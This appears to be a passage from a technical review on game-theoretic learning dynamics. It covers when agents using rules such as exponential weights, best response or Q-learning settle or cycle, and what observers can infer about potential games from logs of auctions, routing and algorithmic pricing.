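The experiment used online mirror descent, a round-by-round relative of exponential weights. Every agent starts by playing all its actions with equal probability. In each round, it multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of a step size times that action's expected payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The step size was 8·t^(−1/20) in round t, which is large for payoffs between 0 and 1. In the first round, an action whose expected payoff is 0.5 higher than another's becomes about 55 times as likely. A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, the relative difference between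 every agent's payoff and its best-response payoff fell to a hundred-millionth or less.

The agents rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 and usually did in games above 0.6. When the researchers instead used 25 random starting points per game, the average pattern was the same, but how often the agents converged varied widely among games with similar potentialness.

These results cover only games with at least one strict equilibrium, an outcome where any agent that deviates alone does worse. The researchers excluded other games because this algorithm can converge only to strict equilibria. About 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium, and all of these would count as failures. A strict equilibrium is also more likely to exist when potentialness is higher. If we don't know whether a game has one, the chance of convergence is therefore lower than in the published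 curves, especially at low potentialness.

When two agents have two actions each, the four moves always form an improvement cycle if potentialness P is below 0.366 and never do if P is above 0.634. Between these limits, they may or may not form one, as the pair of games with θ shows. The calculated limits are close to the experimental thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but they don't carry over to larger games.

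The experimental thresholds also depend on the learning rule. Johnston and colleagues found that random-order best response converges in nearly all many-agent games with a pure equilibrium, yet a typical random game with ten agents and two actions each has a potentialness of about 0.33, which would suggest that learning rarely converges.

For the same reason, an observer can't use the curves to infer high potentialness from convergence. Nearly all large random games have about the same potentialness, so even those where learning converges will mostly have low potentialness. The inference is safer for games from a source known to produce a wide range of potentialness.

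### Auctions and contests

Bichler and colleagues also studied games with more structure, in which two agents bid for one item. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction, it pays the other agent's bid. In an all-pay auction, both agents pay their bids. In a Tullock contest, both also pay their bids, but each agent's chance of winning is its share of the total spending.

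Potentialness was very low for the all-pay auction and much higher for the other three. The learning algorithm converged in those three but not in the all-pay auction, which has no pure equilibrium when the agents know each other's values. Allowing finer bids barely changed potentialness, although it could change the number of pure equilibria.

The first-price and second-price auctions have exactly the same harmonic part. We can show this directly for two bidders. Changing from second-price to first-price costs the winner the difference between the two bids and costs the loser nothing. Whether a bidder wins or loses, its payoff therefore changes by its rival's bid minus the higher bid. A bidder can't affect its rival's bid, so these payoff changes form a game whose exact potential is the negative of the higher bid. Adding such a game doesn't change the harmonic part.

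To vary potentialness while keeping the rest of the structure, the researchers split each auction or contest into two parts and recombined them in different proportions. They ran the algorithm from 100 random starts for each mixture. Each game had its own potentialness threshold, above which the algorithm converged and below which it didn't, and a strict equilibrium appeared at that same threshold. This suggests that convergence depends directly on the strict equilibrium, and that potentialness predicts convergence largely because it indicates whether one exists.

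Private information changed the results. When each bidder knew only its own value and the probabilities of its rival's, potentialness rose with the number of possible values. In some cases, the all-pay auction then had a pure equilibrium in which each bidder's bid depends on its value, and the algorithm found it. The tests used only four possible bids and at most four values, but they show that agents may cycle or settle under the same auction rules, depending on what they know about each other.

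### What a cycle reveals about the agents

The direction of a cycle can show which of two agents wants to match the other's action and which wants to differ. Suppose each agent changes its action only when doing so raises its own payoff. If agent 2 always breaks up matches and agent 1 always restores them, then agent 1 wants to match and agent 2 wants to differ. If play cycles in the opposite direction, the roles are reversed.

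With more agents, the order of moves can show who is reacting to whom. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* gives an example with three agents and two actions, in which agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. Each agent gets 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Unless all three actions are the same, exactly one agent can improve by switching. Its new action matches that of the agent avoiding it, which then switches in turn. The agents therefore move in the order 2, 1, 3 over and over, and an observer can infer that each agent is avoiding the one that moved just before it.

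This game also separates the effects of its potential and harmonic parts. Its potential is the number of pairs of agents whose actions differ, which is 0 if all three match and 2 otherwise. The potential part moves the agents away from the two combinations where all three match. After that, the potential stays at 2, and every gain comes from the harmonic part. The two parts are equally large, so the potentialness is 0.5, but an observer who started recording after the first move would see only the effect of the harmonic part.

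An agent can also keep switching actions without helping to cause the cycle. In the same paper's road-sharing game, one driver wants to avoid a second, who wants to follow the first. A third driver wants to avoid both, but neither of them cares where it goes. The first two keep changing roads whatever the third does, and the third changes roads in response. An observer can tell whether the third driver helps cause the cycle by checking whether the first two drivers' choices depend on the third's.

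However, an observer can't tell from a cycle who loses from each move, because that also depends on the nonstrategic part of the payoffs, which can't be inferred from choices. In ordinary matching pennies, one agent loses exactly what the other gains from each move. If each agent gets an extra 5 whenever the other plays A, the agents cycle in the same way, but both gain when agent 2 moves from B to A while agent 1 plays B. The observer needs outside knowledge to tell these cases apart, for instance that the agents are dividing a fixed sum.

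Agents can also settle in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose two firms share a fixed market, and advertising wins a firm one customer from its rival whatever the rival does. The number of firms that advertise is an exact potential, and both firms end up advertising. Legacci and colleagues point out that a zero-sum game can have a potential, so harmonic games are a better opposite to potential games than zero-sum games are.

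An observer who sees a cycle also can't tell how large the harmonic part is. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, P is 0. If paper beats rock for a stake of 10 and the other two wins are worth 1 each, P rises to 0.43. But each action has the same best response in both games, so agents that best-respond one at a time can produce identical records. To measure the potential and harmonic parts, the observer has to estimate how much an agent gains from each move, including moves the agents rarely make.

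Even accurate estimates are not enough if the agents' payoffs may be in different units. Tripling agent 1's payoffs in matching pennies raises P from 0 to 1/3, and a larger multiple can bring it as close to 1/2 as we like. This happens in the worked example, where agent 1's gains are three times agent 2's and the two agents still want opposite things. Agents using exponential weights in continuous time cycle in all these versions. All the versions are also harmonic under Legacci and colleagues' broader definition, which allows different weights for different agents. An observer who doesn't know the agents' βs therefore can't tell whether a matching-pennies cycle comes from a game with a potentialness of 0 or one of nearly 1/2.

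## When does convergence or cycling mislead?

Agents can cycle in a game with an exact potential if they react too strongly or all at once. They can also settle in a game with no potential, either because of how they learn or because one action is always best. An observer inferring payoffs from behaviour has to allow for both possibilities.

### Cycles from simultaneous moves

Suppose two agents in the coordination game start with different actions, and both best-respond in every round. Each switches to the action the other just played, so they swap actions forever and never match. If only one had switched, they would have matched at once.

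These swaps are not an improvement cycle, because neither agent gains when both move together. The length of the cycle helps distinguish the coordination game from matching pennies. In the coordination game, play repeats every two rounds. In matching pennies, simultaneous best responders go through all four combinations of actions before repeating, because one agent copies its opponent's last action and the other plays the opposite of its opponent's.

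Noise doesn't remove the problem. Auletta and colleagues found that simultaneous logit play makes all four combinations equally frequent in this game, so the agents are mismatched half the time. If they move one at a time with β = 5, they are mismatched only 0.7% of the time. With simultaneous moves at the same β, stretches of matching and swapping each last about 75 rounds on average. At β = 10 they last about 11,000 rounds, so a log of 1,000 rounds will usually contain only one kind, depending on where the agents started.

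### Two agents and two roads

A gradual learning rule can produce a similar cycle. Suppose two drivers choose between identical roads A and B, and the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. If one driver takes road A with probability y, the other expects a delay of 1 + y on road A and 2 − y on road B.

Both drivers use exponential weights with step size a, and we assume that each knows the other's probabilities. If a driver takes road A with probability x, its log-odds are L = log(x/(1 − x)). In each round, they fall by a times the extra expected cost of road A:

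L ← L − a(2y − 1).

If the drivers start with the same probability, they stay identical, so y = x. Near the equal split, 2x − 1 is approximately L/2, and the update becomes

L ← (1 − a/2)·L.

The equal split is stable if 1 − a/2 lies between −1 and 1, so a must be below 4. When a is below 2, the drivers approach the equal split from one side. Between 2 and 4, they overshoot it by less each time. Above 4, they overshoot it by more each time until they reach a two-step cycle. The table shows each driver's probability of taking road A when both start at 0.6.

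| Round | a = 1 | a = 3 | a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.551 | 0.452 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.513 | 0.488 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.810 |
| Long run | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.855 and 0.145 in turn |

The game has an exact potential at every step size. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proved that almost all identical starts lead to the two-step cycle in an example equivalent to a = 5. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2018) proved that the threshold of 4 applies from every identical start except a countable set that land exactly on the equal split.

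In the long run at a = 5, the drivers take the same road 75% of the time, although each would rather have a road to itself. Each could save an average of 0.25 per round by never switching roads, so both have substantial regret. An observer who assumed that they had little regret would conclude that they like sharing a road.

Palaiopanos and colleagues also show that the exact learning rule matters. They compare exponential weights with a linear version that multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost, where ε is the learning rate. In the example equivalent to a = 5, the linear version takes both drivers from 0.6 to almost exactly 0.5 in one round, while the exponential version takes them to 0.356. The linear version lowers a congestion game's expected potential cost in every round until play stops changing, provided the multipliers stay positive. Similarly, three learning rules that are identical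 in continuous time can behave very differently when play proceeds in rounds, even in symmetric games with two actions (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025, *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*).

The two-driver cycle lasts only if both drivers start with the same probabilities. Chotibut and colleagues prove that if the drivers start with different probabilities, they end up on different roads at any step size. At a = 5, a small difference between their log-odds more than doubles in each round of the two-step cycle, so a difference of one part in a million becomes large in about 17 rounds. Even below a = 4, the equal split is stable only for drivers that start identically. The cycle also tends to end if the drivers respond to each other's actual choices instead of probabilities, because their probabilities begin to differ as soon as they happen to take different roads.

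### Chaos and large populations

If the roads differ, large steps can produce chaos. Suppose each driver on road A adds 1 to its cost, and each driver on road B adds 1.4. At the mixed equilibrium, each driver takes road A with probability 0.75. For drivers with identical starts, this equilibrium becomes unstable above a step size of about 4.4. With a step size of 10 and a start of 0.5, the probability of road A goes

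0.500, 0.998, 0.515, 0.997, 0.446, 0.999, 0.750, 0.750, 0.752, 0.744, 0.770, 0.673, 0.929, 0.151.

In the middle of this sequence, the probability stays within 0.01 of the equilibrium for four rounds, so an observer who saw only those rounds would think the drivers had settled.

Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that this example is Li-Yorke chaotic. It has cycles of every length, and an uncountable set of starting points from which any two trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. Chotibut and colleagues extended the result to any two unequal roads, provided that drivers use both at equilibrium and the step size is large enough. But those starting points may be rare. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) points out that one or a few stable cycles can attract almost all starts even in a Li-Yorke chaotic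 system. A proof of Li-Yorke chaos therefore doesn't mean that a typical log will look irregular.

In a large population, the cycles no longer depend on identical starts. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies populations so large that no single driver noticeably affects traffic. If two roads are identical and the cost of each equals its number of users, the equal split is stable only when the step size times the number of drivers is at most 4. At a step size of 0.01, up to 400 drivers settle into the equal split, but with 500, the number on road A alternates between about 428 and 72. Adding drivers can therefore start a cycle even if each one learns the same way as before.

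The average number of drivers on road A is still 250, the equilibrium value. In each round, the log-odds change by a fixed multiple of the difference between the current share and the equilibrium share. Because the log-odds stay bounded, these differences must average to zero over time. The same argument applies to chaotic play on unequal roads. But the average driver's cost is higher than at equilibrium. With 500 drivers, it is about 377 instead of 250, and it approaches twice the equilibrium cost as the population grows. Piliouras and colleagues show that if the cost of each road rises with the pth power of its traffic, the ratio of average cost to equilibrium cost can approach 2^p. An observer who checked only average traffic would miss the cycle and the higher costs.

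Chaos can occur even when drivers differ from one another. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues let drivers have different starting points and learning rates. With the same scale of costs, all the drivers settle if each one's step size times the number of drivers is below 4. If the roads differ and the drivers learn fast enough, chaos appears. Piliouras and colleagues also find chaos when drivers use projected gradient descent, so the problem isn't specific to exponential weights.

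### Exploration and changing payoffs

Exploration can make a potential game look irreversible. Suppose two agents receive the same payoff, which depends on their actions as follows.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1: B | 3 | 2 |

The shared payoff is an exact potential. At each step, one randomly chosen agent picks an action at random with probability 10% and otherwise best-responds, so it picks the better action 95% of the time.

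In one loop, both agents start at A and agent 2 moves first. The first three moves each raise the payoff by 1, and the last lowers it by 3. The loop therefore requires one mistake and its reverse requires three, so the forward loop is 361 times as likely. In 1,000 steps, the agents complete about 11 more forward loops than reverse ones on average, and an observer who applied the test for logit responders would wrongly conclude that the game has no potential.

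With logit response, the loops would balance, because one mistake that lowers the payoff by 3 would be exactly as unlikely, relative to the better choices, as three mistakes together that lower it by 1 each. Agents that explore uniformly ignore how much a mistake lowers the payoff, so the loops don't balance.

Slow convergence to long-run frequencies is not evidence against a potential. The coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma both have potentials, but Auletta and colleagues show that under simultaneous logit play, convergence time grows exponentially with β in the coordination game, while in the prisoner's dilemma it stays below a fixed limit however large β is.

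Changing payoffs can even make a potential game look like matching pennies. Suppose two agents choose between roads A and B, and each cares only about avoiding a toll that alternates between the roads. Neither cares what the other does, and at any moment the number of agents on the toll-free road is an exact potential. Suppose also that agent 1 always reacts first. When the toll moves to road A, agent 1 switches to B and agent 2 follows. When the toll moves to B, they return to A in the same order. An observer who thought the payoffs were fixed would conclude that agent 1 wants to avoid agent 2 and that agent 2 wants to follow agent 1.

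A log that includes decisions to stay would help the observer notice the mistake. Between toll changes, agent 1 stays on the same road as agent 2, but it would leave if it wanted to avoid agent 2.

Agents' perceptions of payoffs may also depend on past play. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) studies drivers who choose between two roads, one of which carries a small risk of severe disruption. The drivers estimate this risk with a running average of past signals, which rise with traffic on that road. For some learning rates, the equilibrium is stable, but periodic and chaotic patterns are too. Whether the same population settles or keeps cycling can then depend on where it starts.

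### Settled frequencies without a potential

Matching pennies is not a potential game, but the frequencies of play can still converge. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when two agents use fictitious play in a finite zero-sum game, the share of rounds in which each agent chooses each action approaches equilibrium play.

For example, suppose two agents playing matching pennies each start with a slight belief that the other favours A, equivalent to half an extra observation. They play the first combination of actions for one round, the next for two rounds, the next for three, and so on, cycling through the four combinations. After 100 stretches, or 5,050 rounds, each combination has been played in between 24% and 26% of rounds.

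Only the frequencies converge here. The agents never stop changing actions, but they change less and less often. An observer who starts watching after 5,050 rounds will first see 101 rounds with the same actions, and could easily mistake this play for a pure equilibrium.

Piliouras and colleagues give a more extreme example with six agents and two actions each. When the agents learn in continuous time from certain symmetric starting points, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium while their current strategies move chaotically.

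### Settled actions without a potential

Actions can also stop changing in a game without a potential. One example is the earlier version of matching pennies with a third action, Exit, changed so that an agent that exits always gets 2 and, if only one agent exits, the other gets 0. As before, the improvement cycle between heads and tails rules out any kind of potential.

But Exit dominates both heads and tails, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. Best responders exit as soon as they move. After 100 rounds of exponential weights with a step size of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, an agent is at most e^(−10), or 0.005%, as likely to play heads as to exit. No-regret learners must also exit in almost every round, because playing heads or tails earns them at least 1 less per round than exiting. If an agent's average regret is at most 0.01, it exits in at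 least 99% of rounds.

We can't infer from this convergence how the agents would respond to each other's heads and tails. More generally, in some games, repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves only one combination of actions. Agents that learn to avoid dominated actions can settle on that combination even if the game has no potential.

However, low regret does not always rule out dominated actions. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret algorithms that choose dominated actions in every round of some congestion games. This is possible when each action an agent chooses is worse than some other action, but no single alternative would have been better on average.

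### Settled mixed strategies without a potential

In matching pennies, ordinary exponential weights spiral slowly outwards, but adding an extrapolation step like the one described earlier makes them spiral inwards. Optimistic learners, for example, forecast the next payoffs by doubling the latest ones and subtracting those from the round before. With a step size of 0.01, each circuit near the equilibrium is about 3% narrower than the last. At this rate, the learners need about 14,000 rounds to halve their distance from equilibrium, so a shorter log could look like a cycle.

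Forgetting can work much faster. If each agent also shrinks its log-odds by 1% per round, the distance halves in about 70 rounds. This shrinkage resembles entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. Actor-critic learners learn a strategy and an estimate of its value together. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (2026) finds that they are chaotic in matching pennies without entropy regularisation and converge with it. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) proves that a smoothed form of regret-based learning converges in competitive games as well as in games with aligned incentives.

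*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) finds that forgetting can also help in games with a potential, by preventing chaos. But it doesn't always prevent cycles. In the two-driver example, forgetting 1% per round lowers the threshold for the two-step cycle from 4 to 3.98.

In all these versions of matching pennies, only the mixed strategies converge, so the observer eventually sees each agent choose its two actions with equal probability. This equal split is also an equilibrium of the coordination game and the two-road game, so it doesn't show whether the agents want to match or differ. Piliouras and colleagues prove a general version of this result for n agents with m ≥ 3 actions each. If a typical game has an equilibrium in which every agent uses all its actions, at least 2^(nm) games share that equilibrium, and no two of them have the same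 incentives even after rescaling payoffs. For two agents with three actions each, that is at least 64 games.

### How much one run should change an observer's mind

We can combine these possibilities using Bayes' rule. We multiply the prior odds that a potential exists by the probability of the observed behaviour if one exists, then divide by the probability of that behaviour if none does.

Suppose an observer initially gives a 50% chance that the game has an ordinal potential. The table shows what the observer should believe after one run under three sets of assumptions. The probabilities of settling are illustrative and don't come from data. They are for long runs, each classified as either settled or cycling.

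| What the observer knows about the agents | Chance of settling with a potential | Chance of settling without one | Belief in a potential after a settled run | Belief in a potential after a cycling run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how they learn | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| They move one at a time and almost always improve | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| They move simultaneously with large steps | 50% | 40% | 56% | 45% |

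In the first row, a settled run multiplies the odds that the game is a potential game by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a cycling run multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Cycling is therefore stronger evidence against a potential than settling is for one, but only if the observer has reason to think that large or simultaneous steps didn't cause the cycling. A settled run is weak evidence in all three rows, because many agents also settle in games that have no potential.

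The observer's starting belief also matters. Johnston and colleagues found that almost no large random game has a potential, so an observer who sees one run settle in such a game should still be almost certain that it has none. If the agents are drivers on a road network, the observer might start out 90% confident that the game has a potential. With the probabilities in the first row, a cycling run would then lower that confidence only to 69%.

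Repeating the same run may add little, because the runs share the same payoffs and learning rules. If ten settled runs were independent, they would multiply the odds of a potential game by 1.5 ten times and raise a 50% belief to 98%. But suppose the percentages in the first row mean that agents always settle in 90% of potential games and 60% of other games, and never settle in the rest. The belief would then rise to 60% after the first settled run and stay there after the other nine. To learn more, the observer has to change the conditions.

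### Interventions that separate the explanations

The table shows how four interventions affect the main examples.

| Intervention | Coordination or two-road game | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Make the steps smaller | Drivers with identical starts settle below a step size of 4 | Agents using ordinary exponential weights keep cycling, but more slowly |
| Let one agent move at a time | The swapping in the coordination game ends after one move | Best responders keep cycling |
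| Vary the starting points | Two drivers end up on different roads unless they start identically | Agents using ordinary exponential weights cycle from almost every start |
| Replace each agent in turn with a script | In the coordination game, both agents copy the script; on the roads, both avoid it | One agent copies the script and the other does the opposite |

An observer who can't change the agents' step size may be able to change the costs instead. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) points out that in a two-road game, only the product of the step size and the costs matters, so halving every cost has the same effect as halving the step size. In a large population, the observer could also reduce the number of drivers.

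The observer needs a longer log when the agents take smaller steps. In matching pennies, reducing the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens a circuit from about 630 rounds to 6,300, so an observer who kept a log of the same length might think that the agents had stopped cycling. Smaller steps can also stop the cycle if the agents forget. With 1% forgetting per round, agents near the equilibrium move away from it at a step size of 0.2 but converge at 0.1.

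We can include these exceptions in the calculation. Suppose seeing the agents cycle has lowered an observer's probability that the game has a potential to 20%. The observer then makes the agents' steps smaller, which would make them settle 95% of the time if the game has a potential and 15% of the time if it doesn't. The probability rises to 61% if the agents settle and falls to about 1% if they keep cycling.

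Varying the starting points is less reliable in large populations, where a cycle can persist despite differences between drivers. In Metaxas and Sapsis's model, play under the same learning rule can also either settle or cycle, depending on the starting points. The observer should therefore vary the step size or order of moves as well as the starting points.

The most direct test is to replace an agent with a script, because this shows how the remaining agent responds to each action without the feedback that causes the cycle. The observer can then run the four-cycle test on the responses. This works only if each agent treats the script as it would treat the other agent, and if the script holds each action long enough for a slow learner to respond.

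An observer can't use a script to learn the remaining agent's preferences between actions it no longer tries. In the game where exiting always gives a payoff of 2, an agent exits under any script. The hidden cycle would appear only if the observer removed the Exit option, so that the agent had to choose between heads and tails.

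## What do the records of deployed AI agents show?

In a real market, an observer can rarely replace an agent with a script or change its step size, and usually has only a log. Pricing software produces some of the longest logs because sellers publish their prices, though they mostly keep their costs and sales private. *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) cites a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing.

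### How a pricing cycle works

Some of these logs show Edgeworth cycles, in which two sellers undercut each other in small steps until one raises its price sharply. The other then undercuts the new price, and the decline starts again. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that such a cycle can be an equilibrium when two firms take turns setting prices.

We can build a cycle in the market that Siegieda (2026) uses in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, with prices scaled up to whole dollars. Two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and take turns choosing a price from $0 to $6. The cheaper firm sells 6 units minus one for each dollar it charges, and the other sells nothing. If the prices are equal, the firms split the sales. Suppose both firms follow the same rule. If both prices are $1, the firm whose turn it is raises its price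 to $4. Otherwise, it picks the price that earns the most right now.

| Turn | Move | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 1 resets | $4 | $1 | $0 | $5 |
| 2 | Firm 2 undercuts | $4 | $3 | $0 | $9 |
| 3 | Firm 1 undercuts | $2 | $3 | $8 | $0 |
| 4 | Firm 2 undercuts | $2 | $1 | $0 | $5 |
| 5 | Firm 1 matches | $1 | $1 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

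In the next five turns, the firms swap roles. Over all ten turns, each earns $32, compared with $25 if both had stayed at $1. The reset costs a firm $2.50 immediately but pays off later. (Each firm would do even better if the other always did the resetting, so this simple rule is not an equilibrium.)

The single-period game has no improvement cycles. A firm that charges more than its rival sells nothing, so an improving move never ends above the rival's price and never raises the higher of the two prices. A short check rules out loops in which the higher price stays the same. By Monderer and Shapley's theorem, the game therefore has a generalised ordinal potential. The firms cycle because their rule takes future profits into account. An observer who assumed that every price change raised the mover's current profit would see an improvement cycle here and wrongly rule out a potential.

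Firms that remember past prices can also hold a price steady when changing it would raise their current profit. Suppose two firms each charge $3 and earn $4.50 per turn, and either could earn $8 for one turn by cutting its price to $2. If the rival would respond by cutting to $1 and prices would never recover, the first firm would earn nothing on the next turn and $2.50 on each turn after that, so a patient firm keeps its price at $3. An observer who ignored the firms' concern for future profit would wrongly infer that undercutting doesn't raise current profit.

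In the log of the cycle, when firm 2 charges $1, firm 1 chooses $1 if its own last price was $2, but $4 if its own last price was $1. A memoryless agent would behave the same way in both cases, so an observer can tell the two kinds of agent apart by grouping an agent's choices by its previous action. It is harder to know what to do next, because if a firm's real decision is which pricing rule to use, it may have made only one decision in the log, however many prices the log contains.

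### Pricing software in real markets

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing behaviour. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), margins rose by 28% in local duopolies where both stations adopted the software, while prices didn't change in local monopolies.

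The comparison with monopolies suggests that margins rose because of how the stations responded to each other. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should have done so in monopolies too. But margins can rise whether or not the stations' game is a potential game. The four-cycle test requires knowing how much each station's gain from changing its price depends on the other's price, and average margins don't show this.

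Leon Musolff examined online sellers in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. Firms that started using repricing tools cut their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by 10%. Some tools offered "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to get competitors to follow. When a seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11%. The resulting price cycles look like Edgeworth cycles, but Maskin and Tirole's model fits the data less well than one in which sellers choose among the limited rules their software offers. Cycles were relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

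In this model, a seller acts by setting its rule. A typical undercutting rule sets a price just below the cheapest competitor's until it reaches a minimum chosen by the seller. A resetting rule does the same but jumps to a maximum price when it reaches its minimum. In the online appendix, Musolff proves that when an undercutting seller faces a resetting seller, there is a continuum of equilibria that differ only in the undercutting seller's minimum and produce identical price paths and payoffs. Even a complete price record therefore can't show which minimum the undercutting seller chose, so it can't show what costs that minimum was meant to cover.

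Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, finds that three of the four major petrol chains in Sweden use rule-based algorithms from outside providers. Where a station has only one competitor within a ten-minute drive, the algorithms appear to respond faster to price cuts than manual pricing does. An observer can learn about the stations' response rules from this, but would need further assumptions to infer their payoffs, because a fast price cut could be the most profitable immediate response or a punishment meant to discourage future cuts.

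*Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol companies that used prices to make offers and counteroffers about how to share profits. They bargained for three years without agreement, and tried several forms of price war, before the price leaders found a way of signalling that led to stable growth in profits. A market could therefore appear to cycle for years before reaching a stable outcome. A firm that cuts its price to send a message may also lower its own profit, and an observer who assumes the cut raised that profit would infer the wrong payoffs. People may have made the pricing decisions in this case, but the same difficulty would arise with software agents.

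### When a selfish firm looks generous

Differences in pricing speed can also mislead an observer. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm whose algorithm reacts to a slower rival's price before the rival can change it again. The rival cares only about its current profit, so it can't take part in ordinary collusion, yet prices can rise well above the competitive level.

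Suppose each of two firms has no costs and sells 1 − p + 0.5q units, where p is its own price and q is the other firm's. If they set prices simultaneously, the equilibrium price is about 0.67. This game has an exact potential because the mixed derivatives of the two firms' profits are equal (both are 0.5).

Suppose firm 1's algorithm instantly matches firm 2's price. If firm 2 charges p, both firms charge p, so firm 2 earns p(1 − 0.5p). This profit is highest at p = 1, the price a cartel would choose. Brown and MacKay find that immediate price matching also leads to the collusive outcome in their more general model.

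An observer who didn't know about the matching would see both firms charge 1, although firm 2's best response to a fixed price of 1 would be 0.75. To explain the higher price, the observer could use a formula like the one Yao and colleagues fitted to language models, in which an agent maximises its own payoff plus θ times the other's. The formula fits only if θ = 1, so firm 2 would appear to give firm 1's profit the same weight as its own, even though its objective includes only its own current profit.

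The observer could also wrongly conclude that the game has no exact potential. Firm 1 copies firm 2, while firm 2 has no reason to respond to firm 1's previous price, so influence seems to run in only one direction. That would rule out an exact potential if the firms were responding to single-period payoffs.

Firm 2, the slower firm, doesn't need to understand firm 1's algorithm for this to happen. In one extension of the model, firm 2 sees only its own prices and profits and adjusts its price in whichever direction raises profit. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, outcomes quickly converge to what they would be if firm 2 knew the algorithm.

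There is some market evidence that pricing speed matters. Brown and MacKay summarise a 2025 study in which Byrne and co-authors examined a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly observe and react to its rivals' prices. The study found that differences in how often firms change prices lead to higher prices. An observer can also use such a settlement as an intervention. If a rival's pricing changes when the retailer slows down, part of the rival's earlier behaviour was a response to the retailer's speed.

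### Simulated agents with known payoffs

In simulations, researchers choose the payoffs, so they can check what an observer would get wrong. Many of these simulations use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps updating its estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that two Q-learners setting prices simultaneously can learn to keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020), the agents took turns setting prices instead. They often settled on a high price when there were few possible prices, but as the number of possible prices grew, they increasingly priced in Edgeworth cycles, which were generally not equilibria.

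In the basic version of Siegieda's simulations, two identical Q-learners, each of which remembers its rival's last price, play for 500,000 periods. The payoffs and learning rule are the same in all 1,000 runs, and only the random numbers differ. Fewer than half of the runs settle at the monopoly price ($3 in the scaled-up example). Others settle at a different high price or end in incomplete Edgeworth cycles. So whether a run settles or cycles can depend on chance early in learning, and an observer who saw two markets behave differently couldn't conclude that their payoffs differed.

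Giving the two firms memories of different lengths reduces or eliminates cycling and makes fixed prices more common. Siegieda also points out that these differences are lost in averages, since an average price of 0.42 on the original scale could come from a mixture of runs with steady prices and runs with cycles.

A steady price can also hide the effect of outside conditions. In Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Q-learners that value future profits highly charge the same high price whether they observe high or low demand. An observer might wrongly infer that demand doesn't affect their gains from changing price.

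How far these results apply to real markets is unclear. Klein notes that real pricing software is unlikely to rely entirely on Q-learning. *Artificial Collusion*, a later paper on the same algorithms, finds that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. It also objects that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm from the same moment. The simulations are better evidence of how observers can be mistaken than of how often real firms collude.

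*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) provides a clear test because its game has an exact potential. In each round, 100 drivers choose among three routes: up, down and cross. Cross uses the congestible link from each of the other two. Cross is never slower than the other routes, whatever the other drivers do, but if everyone chooses it, each trip takes 2 units of time, compared with 1.5 if half the drivers went up and half down. Throughout, the drivers explore by choosing a random route 1% of the time.

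The drivers don't settle at the equilibrium. Average costs drop suddenly towards 1.5, rise slowly back towards 2, and drop again. With a learning rate of 0.7, the cycles are short and the gradual rise takes up most of each one. With a learning rate of 0.01, they are much longer. So these cycles persist when the agents learn slowly, unlike cycles caused by large steps.

The cycles arise because each driver learns the payoff only of the route it takes, so its estimates for the other routes go out of date. When Carissimo and colleagues also let drivers update their estimates for the routes they didn't take, at the same rate, the cycles could disappear completely. This adds an intervention to those in the previous section, for observers who can show every agent the payoffs of the actions it didn't choose. If the cycle then stops, missing information was probably the cause.

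### Language models in repeated games

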